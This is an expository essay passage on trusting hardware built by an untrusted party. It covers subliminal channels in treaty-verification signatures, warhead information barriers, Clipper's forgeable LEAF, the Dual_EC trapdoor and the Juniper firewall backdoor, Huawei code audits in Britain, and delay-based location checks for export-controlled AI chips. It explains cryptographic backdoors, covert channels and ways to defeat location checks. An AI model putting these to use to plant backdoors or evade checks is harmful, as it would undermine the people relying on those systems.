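Ten hidden bits per reply would have ruined the scheme, because ten bits can take 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 values, enough to give every silo its own number. A hundred such replies would have given the Soviets a target list, with only a tenth as many silos to hit. At first Simmons could hide only a couple of bits in a message. But a package that sent two at a time could still have revealed its silo number in five replies, if Moscow could tell that they came from the same package.

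The historical details are less certain than the arithmetic. Schmeh (2018) writes in *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* that the defence company TRW had developed the system with the NSA and all the experts had approved it before it reached Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. The NSA accepted that Simmons's method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. Simmons published the story about twenty years later from old notes he no longer fully understood, and Schmeh could not reconstruct how the original method worked. A reader of Schmeh's blog suspected that the missile was the MX rather than the Minuteman. The United States never built the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost rather than the flaw.

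A modern device could send the inspector a hidden message without sharing its signing key. Anderson describes how to hide ten bits in a signature made with the Digital Signature Algorithm, a later American standard. The inspector knows in advance which ten positions in the signature will carry the message. The device tries one random number after another until those positions contain the message, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. A small processor can do that quickly, and every signature it sends is valid.

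### Taking away the device's choice

A subliminal channel works only if the device can choose among valid signatures. Anderson's remedy is a signature scheme with no random element, such as RSA, in which each message has only one valid signature. The host can check that signature and know that the device could not have sent a different valid one.

Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, took another route and let the host interfere with the messages. The device proves that a reading is genuine by answering random questions from the inspector, and everything passes through the host:

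1. The device sends an opening number. The host multiplies it by a random number of its own and forwards the product.
2. The inspector sends back a row of random bits as its question. The host scrambles these too, because they could contain secret instructions for the device.
3. The device replies with another number. The host checks that the reply is correct, multiplies it by a factor that matches the one it used before, and forwards the result.

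The inspector's final check still works because the host's two factors match. The host's randomness hides any pattern the device put into its numbers. The inspector does not have to trust the host for this, since the host still cannot answer the questions without the device's secret.

Desmedt acknowledged that the device could still send hidden information. It could vary the timing of its replies by tiny amounts, which calls for a separate remedy. It could deliberately give a wrong answer to make the host stop the exchange, which sends one bit, although the host would notice. Its public key could also contain a message, but only a limited one, because the key stays the same. In 1998 Simmons returned to the subject in *Results concerning the bandwidth of subliminal channels* and asked whether a channel with no hidden capacity was a contradiction in terms. For a host protecting secrets such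 as missile locations, the practical aim is to make the remaining capacity too small to matter.

### Who builds the box?

A decade earlier, in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons had announced a complete solution to the problem of trustworthy treaty data. He linked two or more authentication channels, each controlled by a different party, so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. The scheme did not require anyone to keep data secret, and a reading could be forged undetected only if all the parties conspired. An outside arbiter could confirm that the data were genuine.

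But Simmons assumed that a working data-collection system already existed and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating the data. Whichever side builds such a system, the other will suspect that it has hidden functions.

The designers of the seismic stations gave the seismometers some physical protection by putting them in a steel tube, lowering it into a borehole and filling the hole with concrete. The seismometers would detect any attempt to dig them out. The package had to generate its signing keys internally after both sides had sealed it. Otherwise, as Anderson points out, a government could disown an embarrassing reading by claiming that the official who made the keys had defected and forged it.

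To deal with hidden functions, engineers proposed that one side build several identical units and the other side choose some at random to take apart. Suppose the builder delivers ten units and the other side dismantles nine and installs the tenth. If one unit is rigged, it has a one in ten chance of being installed. If two are rigged, the other side is certain to open at least one of them. Nine units are wasted for every one installed, because nobody would trust a unit that the other side had dismantled and put back together.

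Selecting units at random for inspection, which researchers have since suggested for AI chips, works only if the examiners can recognise a rigged unit when they open one. The Swiss army's specialists could not do this with a Crypto AG machine. Random selection also does not help if every unit has the same well-hidden flaw.

### Measuring a warhead without learning its design

The problem became harder when governments considered verifying the warheads themselves. An inspector watching a dismantling needs to know that the object is a real weapon, not a dummy. The radiation measurements that could confirm this might also reveal how the weapon works. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says fear of such leaks has kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

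Specialists divide checking the equipment into two tasks. In certification, the host checks that the device is safe near nuclear weapons and does not store or transmit anything sensitive. In authentication, the inspector checks that the device works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. A device supplied by the host is easy to certify but hard to authenticate, and the reverse is true of one supplied by the inspector. The tasks also interfere with each other. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, note that certification may leave the host alone with the equipment, an ideal opportunity to tamper with it.

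From the 1990s, the main technical answer was the information barrier, a sealed unit that compares the detector's raw data with criteria the parties have agreed and shows only a pass or a fail. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on one between 1996 and 2002. The inspector then has to trust the barrier, which could be rigged to show "pass" whatever the detector measured. In *Design Guidelines for Authentication*, Geelhood (2001) advised engineers to lay out components so that examiners could see them easily, to disable unused hardware, and to do without an operating system if possible. Software suppliers were to hand over the commented source code and the tools used to build it.

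Britain and Norway tried joint development, starting in 2007. This was harder because Norway has no nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it make them. The partners agreed on a single design and built a prototype in each country from cheap commercial parts. The device tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in a sample exceeds an agreed threshold, without displaying the ratio.

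They also rehearsed inspections, first in 2008 and 2009, using Norwegian buildings to stand in for a nuclear weapons complex. The UK government's *Presentation on the UK Norway Initiative on nuclear warhead dismantlement verification* lists a mock-up weapon with a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium or uranium. In the 2010 exercise, according to the UK government (2012), a fictional country called Torland hosted inspectors from Luvania. Luvania had to satisfy itself that Torland's declaration was true and track the weapon without a break through dismantling, while Torland had to prove its compliance without revealing secrets.

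Joint design did not remove the tension. Hoibraten (2011), in *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration*, reported that it was difficult to give inspectors enough information to satisfy them without helping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that a barrier was only as good as the trust both parties placed in it. The partners' later progress report, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, lists six exercises, some with university participants from countries including Egypt, Russia and South Africa. By 2015 the partners were still studying how to build equipment that both sides could keep trusting.

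The United States and Britain ran a comparable exercise in 2010 and 2011, playing the fictional nuclear powers Tachonia and Avalonia. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the two sides first negotiated which instruments to use and then how to use them. Both exercises paired close partners, who could act as if they distrusted each other but had little reason to attack each other's equipment.

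### Five hundred parts that anyone can X-ray

Digital chips are the weak point of most information barriers. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out that a barrier may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres in size, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, which have larger components. Kowitt and colleagues instead used an analog barrier with no digital electronics.

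Their instrument fires pulses of neutrons through the object. Fast neutrons reach the detector before slow ones, so a neutron's arrival time reveals its energy, and each isotope of uranium absorbs neutrons at characteristic energies. An inspector could learn a great deal about a warhead from a complete record of arrivals, so the circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within time windows the parties have agreed on in advance. A capacitor that charges at a steady rate serves as the clock, and a row of lights shows the total in binary.

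The inspector compares the count for a suspect object with the count for a reference warhead, perhaps one taken from a randomly chosen missile. To stop the inspector from working out the warhead's design from the counts, the host places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam. The foil affects both measurements equally, so genuine warheads still match the reference.

In the laboratory, plates of highly enriched uranium represented a real weapon and plates of depleted uranium a fake. Repeated measurements of the enriched plates agreed, and the depleted plates gave a clearly different result. The circuit has about 500 parts, all large enough to X-ray or cut open, and the raw detector signal passes through only fifteen. But someone could still swap a part at the factory or during shipping, and Kowitt and colleagues leave authentication of the detector, power supply, cables and neutron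 generator to future work.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes another laboratory system, which compares an object with a reference warhead and is meant to reveal nothing about either one's design. It requires at least one warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine.

If a digital instrument is unavoidable, the inspector can at least test whether it has changed while in the host's hands. Vavrek and colleagues ran a gamma-ray detector through a secret sequence of random settings, such as different voltages and measuring times, and recorded the results. They later replayed the sequence and looked for differences too large to be due to chance. In one of the attacks they simulated, malicious code duplicated 10 per cent of the detector's counts during an inspection whose time was known in advance. This would let a host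 remove 10 per cent of a weapon's radioactive material and still show 99 per cent of the expected count (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99). The test caught this attack and one other. The test has to take place after the host has given up control of the equipment, because otherwise the host could undo its changes first.

### What negotiators accepted

New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each until it expired in February 2026, used much simpler equipment. Inspectors could bring only neutron detectors with commercial counters, which they used mainly to confirm that certain objects on delivery systems were not nuclear. Inspectors who supplied the equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present. Between inspections, the host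 kept the equipment in its own storage.

The inspector had far weaker safeguards. According to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors authenticated the equipment mostly by holding a radioactive source near the detector to see whether the count went up, and did little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering. The two governments could accept this because the measurement revealed so little and so little depended on it. Information barriers, subliminal-free protocols and comparisons with a reference warhead have been used only in laboratories and exercises.

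Authenticated sensor data came into regular use in the worldwide network that monitors for nuclear tests, which operates even though the 1996 test-ban treaty has not entered into force. A Sandia National Laboratories study, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes locked vaults with switches that report intruders. It also describes a check that needs no cryptography, in which analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network. A large explosion shakes the ground at many stations, so a host that falsified one station's record would also have to explain the signals recorded at the others.

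## 1993 to 2021: distrust spreads to ordinary commercial hardware

Two governments negotiating over missiles could argue for years about who should build a sensor, but organisations buying telephones, firewalls and mobile base stations had to choose from what manufacturers offered. They usually did not see the design, and from the 1990s they had growing reason to wonder which governments had influenced it.

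### Government access announced in advance

In April 1993 the American government proposed an encryption chip that officials could unlock, and it said so openly. The NSA designed this Clipper chip for telephones and other communications equipment. It encrypted calls with a strong cipher called Skipjack, which used an 80-bit key, but the government kept a means of recovering that key. This arrangement is called key escrow. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, explained how it worked:

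1. Each chip has a serial number and its own unit key. Two escrow agencies each hold a share of the unit key, and one share is useless without the other.
2. At the start of a call the two chips agree on a session key. The sending chip encrypts a copy of it with the unit key and adds the serial number and a 16-bit checksum. It then encrypts the whole package with a "family key" that all Clipper chips share. The result is a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF.
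3. The receiving chip refuses to decrypt the call until it has a valid LEAF.
4. Police who have tapped the line open the LEAF with the family key, read the serial number and ask the agencies for the two shares. Together these give the unit key, which unlocks the session key.

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how the chips stopped people from using Skipjack without sending a genuine LEAF. The receiving chip does not have the sender's unit key, so it cannot check whether the encrypted session key in the LEAF is real. It can only verify the checksum, and a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 (2<sup>16</sup>) chance of passing.

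Blaze used a plug-in card with a related chip, supplied by the NSA, to confirm that a search of about that length produced a LEAF that another chip would accept but the police could not use. At ten attempts a second, the search would take less than two hours. A user could then use the strong cipher and prevent government access. NIST (1994), the American standards agency, replied that key escrow had met its basic design objective and that its use was voluntary.

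The flaw damaged the government's interests rather than the user's. Foreign buyers' more basic objection was that the American government would hold the keys to their calls. Americans could use whatever encryption they liked at home, but the law treated it as a munition, and a company that made ciphers the government could not break had no hope of an export licence. Manufacturers therefore had to choose between strong encryption that they could not sell abroad and Clipper's escrowed encryption, which was to be freely exportable but which foreigners had good reason to refuse.

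In 1992, AT&T announced a telephone encryptor that used DES, the published American cipher. The government persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost over $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the originals. The NSA had arranged the removal of DES from the Dutch PX-1000 in much the same way a decade earlier. This time buyers knew what had replaced DES, and no other company released a full product based on Clipper.

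Distrust was probably not the only reason Clipper failed. Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even with a better checksum, because a growing database of keys would have tempted other eavesdroppers and because software was making encryption almost free while Clipper required a special chip. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the government abandoned the project in 1996 and that Nvidia cited Clipper as a cautionary tale when denying the accusations. By the end of the decade American officials had also relaxed the export rules, and mass-market products could use strong encryption without a special licence.

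Because the government announced its access, buyers could refuse it, a choice Crypto AG's customers never had. But the NSA kept the chip's cipher, Skipjack, secret until 1998, and the chip's tamper-resistant casing protected it from examination. Even buyers who did not mind the police having a key therefore had to trust an unpublished NSA cipher.

### Constants with a possible secret

Publishing an algorithm does not necessarily solve this problem either. Encryption devices need random numbers, especially to make keys. They usually calculate these numbers from a secret internal state, which they update after each output. Anyone who learns the state can predict later outputs. In 2007 NIST standardised a generator called Dual_EC, which the NSA had championed, according to CIO's *Juniper VPN backdoor*. Its formula and two constants, *P* and *Q*, were public.

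A simplified generator shows why the constants matter. Let *Q* = 5 and *P* = 10. If the current state is *s*, the output is *Q*<sup>*s*</sup> mod 23 and the next state is *P*<sup>*s*</sup> mod 23. Whoever chose the constants knows something that the user does not, namely that *P* = *Q*<sup>3</sup> mod 23, since 5<sup>3</sup> is 125, or 10 more than five times 23. It follows that

(*Q*<sup>*s*</sup>)<sup>3</sup> = (*Q*<sup>3</sup>)<sup>*s*</sup> = *P*<sup>*s*</sup> (mod 23),

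so cubing an output gives the next state:

| Step | Secret state | Output | Next state | Output cubed, mod 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 13 | 13 |

An eavesdropper who sees the 17 and knows the exponent 3 can calculate the state, 14, and from that the next output, 13, before the device produces it. With numbers this small, anyone could find the exponent by trial and error.

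Dual_EC replaces these powers with arithmetic on points of an elliptic curve, where the equivalent search is infeasible. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in a conference talk that it also cuts off part of each output, so an attacker has to guess the missing part. This adds some work but does not prevent the attack.

In 2007, two cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, drew attention to the weakness in Dual_EC. They showed that whoever picked its constants could have kept a number that made the output predictable, but they could not show that anyone had done so. Crypto AG's customers had failed to find the flaws in their machines partly because the algorithms were secret. The Dual_EC standard was public, but outsiders still could not settle the question by reading it, because the number, if anyone had kept it, was not in the text.

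The designers could have prevented the doubt by deriving the constants from a public random procedure that left them no choice of values. Treaty engineers preferred signature schemes with only one valid signature per message for a similar reason.

Suspicion grew in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC. CPO Magazine reports that RSA, an American security company, had accepted a $10 million contract to build Dual_EC into some of its products. The NSA had influenced both the private company and the public standard that RSA's customers had chosen.

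### The Juniper firewalls

In December 2015, the Dual_EC affair became more than an argument about what the NSA could do, when the American company Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Organisations used these firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between offices over the public internet.

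The code created two weaknesses. One was a conventional backdoor in the password check for remote administrators, according to Maskiewicz's thesis on the case. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic without accessing the firewall. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2016) traced the second weakness to the Dual_EC random number generator. Juniper had been using Dual_EC with a different value of *Q* from the standard's. Someone replaced Juniper's value with another, presumably one whose hidden relation to *P* they knew.

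When two VPN devices set up a connection, they send some random numbers openly and keep others secret. An eavesdropper who can calculate the secret numbers from the open ones can recover the key without breaking the cipher. The intruder only had to change a few constants to make this possible. Green's *On Juniper backdoor* (2015) dated the change to 2012, so it went unnoticed in Juniper's own product for about three years.

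Juniper had said in 2013 that ScreenOS contained countermeasures against a badly chosen *Q*. Checkoway and colleagues found that the countermeasures did not work, and that the firewalls had been vulnerable since 2008 to anyone who could choose *Q*. They demonstrated this by installing their own *Q* in a real NetScreen device and decrypting its traffic.

Nobody has publicly proved who replaced the constant, though CPO Magazine mentions suspicions of Chinese government backing. The firewall already contained a generator whose design allowed a backdoor, so the intruder only had to replace *Q*. CIO noted that Juniper's December patch restored the earlier value of *Q*, which shut out the intruder but left customers relying on whoever had chosen that value.

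The best practical argument against building special access into a product, even for a trusted government, is that the agency asking for it cannot be sure of remaining the only one to use it. The Cubans who broke Crypto AG's H-460 did not lock anyone else out, but the intruder at Juniper took control of the mechanism.

Attestation would not have caught the change, because the altered constants were in the ScreenOS releases that Juniper itself distributed.

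### Equipment altered on the way to the buyer

A product can also be compromised after it leaves the factory. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald, one of the reporters who had received documents from Snowden, published an internal NSA newsletter from 2010 in his book *No Place to Hide*. It described how the agency intercepted shipments of network equipment to foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed surveillance implants, repackaged the devices and sent them on. A photograph showed technicians opening a box from Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama that such operations undermined confidence in the industry.

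Reading Cisco's source code would not have revealed the agency's changes to the customer, because the agency made them after Cisco had finished. A more useful test compares the device that arrives with the one that left the factory. Attestation is well suited to this if the implant alters software that the device measures, but it does not help if the vendor state can also obtain the maker's signing keys or if the implant is a separate piece of hardware.

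The amount of business American firms lost because of the disclosures is hard to establish. Cisco told investors in November 2013 that orders from China and other large emerging markets had fallen, and its executives named the surveillance revelations as one cause in China. Cisco made that statement six months before Greenwald published the newsletter, and the order figures did not separate the effects of political distrust from those of weak economies and competition. Cisco later offered to ship sensitive customers' equipment to addresses with no visible connection to them, which suggests that some buyers were worried enough to ask for this.

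The open-source project CrypTech (2017) began in response to the Snowden disclosures and to signs that someone had been systematically weakening cryptographic hardware. Its members set out to design a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and performs encryption, and to publish the software, circuit diagrams, board layout and parts list needed to build and audit one. They put the logic on an FPGA, a chip that the user configures after manufacture, so that the chip's maker does not fix the cryptographic design. This approach is an option for a small device that handles keys, but it would be far harder for a national telephone network, which has to buy complex equipment from one of a few large manufacturers.

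### A British laboratory that Huawei paid for

Huawei, a Chinese company, won a large contract in 2004 to upgrade the network of BT, Britain's main telephone company, and later supplied most of BT's rivals. In 2010, under an agreement with the British government, it opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and gave it access to source code, the human-readable text of Huawei's programs. The staff had to be British nationals with the same security clearance as intelligence officers. The managing director until 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

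After a parliamentary committee called for stronger supervision, the government set up the HCSEC Oversight Board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The board's first report, *HCSEC Report*, described 25 employees who examined individual products and tested them in copies of real operators' networks. Outside auditors checked every year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering.

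The auditors found only minor problems. In the 2016 report, which the National Security Archive has published, they noted that Huawei's British chief executive could set the managing director's bonus and so might influence the centre's work. The board accepted this as a known risk. The centre seems to have been more independent than one might expect of a laboratory that depended on the company it was investigating.

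The analysts in Banbury could read the manufacturer's code, ask its engineers to explain it and see problems fixed. Few buyer states have ever had this much access to foreign equipment. But reading the code was useful only if the telephone networks were running the same code.

### Whether the code matched the equipment

A program called a compiler translates the source code for telephone equipment into a binary, a file of instructions for the processor. The developers' project Reproducible Builds (2017) points out that even if the source code is harmless, the binary may come from a malicious builder or a compromised compiler. The remedy is to make compilation repeatable, so that the same source always yields the same binary. In *Free software activities in April 2017*, the software developer Lamb (2017) explained that independent parties can then compile the code themselves and compare their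 binaries with the one supplied.

HCSEC called its version of this test binary equivalence. The centre would build a product from the source code in Banbury and compare it with the version that Huawei had released from China. The two did not have to be identical in every bit, but the analysts had to be able to explain any differences. The board's annual reports show how slowly this went:

| Report | Match between reviewed code and installed product | Board's overall judgement |
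|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Centre developing tools for the comparison | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2016 | Early work "shows promise" | Assurance appropriate for the current stage |
| 2017 | Not shown; Huawei had delivered only part of its code and could not repeat its own builds | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2018 | Repeatable build for one of four pilot products, not yet in use | Only limited assurance |
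| 2019 | Still not shown for any installed product | Only limited assurance |
| 2020 | Shown for eight builds | Only limited assurance |
| 2021 | Eight builds in 2020, with all new releases promised | No overall improvement in software quality |

The 2017 entry looks odd because there was evidence that undermined the board's favourable conclusion, which the government repeated when it published *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* reports that Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only a subset of source code for the centre. When the company delivered the packages again by the end of 2017, every one contained more code than before. Huawei had also failed to get a consistent binary when it built a product repeatedly. The board did not reduce its assurance to "limited" until 2018.

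The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian analysis from that year, concluded that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant to the equipment in use. It claimed that the last three reports had all acknowledged the mismatch. This criticism was fair for the 2017 and 2018 reports but exaggerates the 2016 report, which described the comparison as difficult work that was going well.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* marked the low point in efforts to reproduce Huawei's software builds. Only one product had a repeatable build, and no British operator could install it because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. Analysts investigating why the remaining products were so hard to reproduce found leftover code from earlier builds on the machines that compiled new ones, some compilers whose output varied between runs, and significant differences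 between components with the same version number. The board doubted whether it was worth continuing the comparison until Huawei had overhauled the whole build process.

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had verified eight builds by the following year. These had taken special efforts, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that dealt with Huawei, had no confidence that the company could keep them up. Ten years after the laboratory opened, Huawei promised matching code for every official release of its network products sold into Britain from December 2020.

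Irregular builds are suspicious but not strong evidence of deceit. The board thought that a modern engineering process would normally link source to binary as a side effect. Yet in 2017 Lamb was working on a grant to make free software reproducible, and dozens of others were contributing, so this ability was far from universal. The project's founders wanted to prove that binaries matched their source, which most software users took for granted, whatever their supplier.

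### Bad engineering and bad intent

A perfect match between the two binaries shows that the analysts have been reading the right source code, but they may still overlook flaws in it. The board warned in 2019 that a match "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security". Also, if the centre compiles the code with the same corrupted compiler that Huawei uses, the binaries will match even though both are compromised.

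In 2018 the analysts completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators. Some were elementary, such as default passwords or code that a stranger could crash by sending it malformed data. Huawei also relied on an old operating system in which a flaw in any one process could expose all the others on the same circuit board. Replacing it meant visiting equipment all over the country, and at the end of 2020 a quarter of the affected boards still ran it.

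In 2019 the centre discovered critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's fixed-line network equipment, in code that ordinary users' connections could reach. British operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action. Huawei fixed the flaws but introduced another major one in the process, and the NCSC required the company to rewrite the code.

The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that they resulted from Chinese state interference. The digital-rights campaigner John Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, dismissed them as typical of the whole industry. Both judgements are plausible, but a fair comparison is impossible because no other supplier had opened its code to a comparable public inquiry. The NCSC also could not have proved that none of the defects was deliberate. A careful saboteur would plant a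 flaw that resembled an ordinary programming error, which would attract little attention among hundreds of real ones. Crypto AG's owners had similarly insisted that any weakness in their algorithms should look like a mistake.

Whether a flaw was planted may not matter much to a telephone operator, since an attacker can exploit it either way. The NCSC took this view in practice, and wanted the flaws fixed and the networks arranged so that outsiders could not easily reach the equipment. Intent matters more when a state decides on future purchases, because a careless supplier may improve, while a hostile one will learn from each inspection what the inspectors can find.

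The centre's small size also limited its inspections. It had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and could examine each relevant product about once every two years. In 2019 it had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because the four British operators did not all use the same one. Huawei said the versions came from a single worldwide product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this and could not rely on inspections in other countries.

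Huawei also took a risk by giving its source code to people cleared by GCHQ, which spies on foreign communications as well as protecting British ones. The centre normally reported a vulnerability to the NCSC, the operators and Huawei at the same time. In a case of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details while Britain protected its own networks, as it did in 2019. There is no evidence that GCHQ used such knowledge against Huawei's customers elsewhere. But those customers had no part in the arrangement, and their governments could reasonably worry that inspections meant to reassure Britain had shown British intelligence how to get into their telephone systems.

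### The American rule that changed the decision

Despite these findings, the British government decided in January 2020 to let operators use Huawei equipment under restrictions. One condition was a special plan for managing the risk, which included the centre's continued work. On 14 July, the government reversed this decision and announced that operators would have to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by 2027.

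The inspectors had not found a backdoor in the meantime. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, the change followed American export rules of May 2020, which extended American control over products made abroad with American technology. The NCSC feared that the rules would prevent it and the centre from giving sufficient assurance about some future products, and advised operators to stop buying them.

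The previous year's report helps explain its reasoning. The United States had placed Huawei on a trade blacklist, the Entity List, in May 2019. Huawei responded by replacing American components with parts from other designers, and the centre began receiving the modified products late that year. The analysts had built their knowledge, and many of their tools, around the older equipment, so they expected to need much more work on the hardware to reach the same level of confidence. This would limit how many products Britain could approve.

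This explanation is credible but probably incomplete. Washington had been urging its allies for some time to exclude Huawei, and a technical reason was convenient for a government reversing a decision it had defended six months earlier. Either way, the United States, as well as the vendor state, could affect whether the equipment was fit to buy. It neither made nor used the base stations, but it could change what was inside them by controlling the components and tools used to make them.

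The sanctions also covered the HCSEC laboratory, which was on the Entity List because it belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary. It had trouble getting some of the equipment and software it needed to test Huawei's products. On 1 November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company. It had 39 staff and continued to inspect the equipment that remained in British networks, but it had fewer and fewer new products to examine.

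## 2024 to 2026: American plans for AI chips that report on themselves

American export rules had made Huawei's equipment harder for British inspectors to assess. They also gave researchers and lawmakers a reason to want chips that report on themselves. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have taken many there anyway.

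Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives some of the evidence that restricted chips are smuggled into China. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold Nvidia's H100, a restricted data-centre chip. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China through South-East Asian ports in three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, maintained that there was no evidence of any diversion. According to Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, a shell company usually imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

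The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few people to investigate where exported chips end up. Tim Fist, an engineer turned policy researcher, told Reuters that BIS had no idea which chips to look into first. Location checks would at least separate the chips that were very probably still in the right country from those that deserved investigation.

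O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, set out most of the technical options after a workshop in August 2024. They range from software that customers can already install to ideas that exist only on paper:

| Mechanism | What leaves the data centre | Who receives it | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet-monitoring software | Data on the chips' health, load and identity | Nvidia, which shows it to the customer | Available and optional |
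| Location check by signal delay | A signed reply from each chip | Whoever runs the timing servers | Prototype, demonstrated on H100s |
| Usage reports | Signed figures on what the chips have been doing | A regulator, auditor or treaty partner | Proposal |
| Limits on linking chips | Proof of which chips are connected | A regulator | Proposal |
| Offline licensing | Only the request for a new licence | The licence issuer | Proposal for AI chips |

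### How a delay limits a distance

Nvidia's own software can already estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies. A government needs a check that is harder to fool, because the chip's owner may be the smuggler. It would work like this:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has, and sends back the result.
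3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The number has to be random so that nobody can prepare the signed reply in advance. Because the signal makes the journey twice, the distance *d* is limited by

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2,

where *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 150 km. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, which gives about 100 km.

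| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light | Limit if the whole route is fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 4 ms | 600 km | 400 km |
| 13 ms | 1,950 km | 1,300 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Suppose a chip is meant to be in the Malaysian state of Johor and the server is in neighboring Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 ms. A reply within 4 ms therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. A reply after 20 ms is inconclusive. The chip could be up to 3,000 km away, far enough to include Hainan and Hong Kong, but it could also still be in Johor behind a congested connection.

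The check can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but a slow reply cannot show that it is in China. Only a quick reply to a server near China could show that, and a smuggler could prevent one by delaying the chip's answer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements leave that possible. Using several servers narrows the area, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

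The fibre figure is more precise but less safe. Signals on the public internet take indirect routes and wait in queues, so some methods use typical delays to estimate the distance. An owner with a private line or a satellite link could reply faster than is typical, making the chip seem closer to the server than it was. The 150 km limit still holds because no signal can travel faster than light. The chip's computing time also adds to the measured delay. If signing takes 2 ms, a chip in the same building as the server could appear to be up to 300 km away.

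### Keys and servers

The calculation assumes that the private key has never left the chip, so even the chip's owner must be unable to read it. An owner who could read the key could copy it to a processor near the server and send the chip to China. Relaying the messages would be less effective. A computer in Johor could pass the random number on to a chip in Shenzhen, but the signed reply would have to travel back, and the delay would reveal the relay.

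The server's position and clock must also be correct. An intruder who altered the clock could make distant chips look near, and a flood of junk traffic could disable the server. O'Gara and colleagues recommend using many well-protected servers and repeating the measurements. One method they cite still works if some servers are compromised.

IAPS estimated that the network would need 100 to 500 servers near the world's major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The demonstration on H100s instead used servers rented from Google. Renting would be cheaper, but the regulator would have to rely on Google for the servers' locations.

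Satellite navigation is a poor substitute because GPS signals do not get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake. Some newer satellite services authenticate their signals, which could help at sites close to a border. The owner would have to install an antenna, and some schemes would also need a secure clock near the chip.

### What an outsider would learn

One successful check shows that a chip is switched on and within a certain distance of a server. Grunewald and other supporters stress that the method does not give an exact location or expose the data the chip is processing. But a government that kept the results for every chip could count the accelerators in each area and notice when new ones arrived or when thousands stopped replying at once. If the servers were close to the data centres, an area might contain only one site. A buyer state that treats its computing capacity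 as a military secret would probably object to such an inventory, even if each message were harmless on its own.

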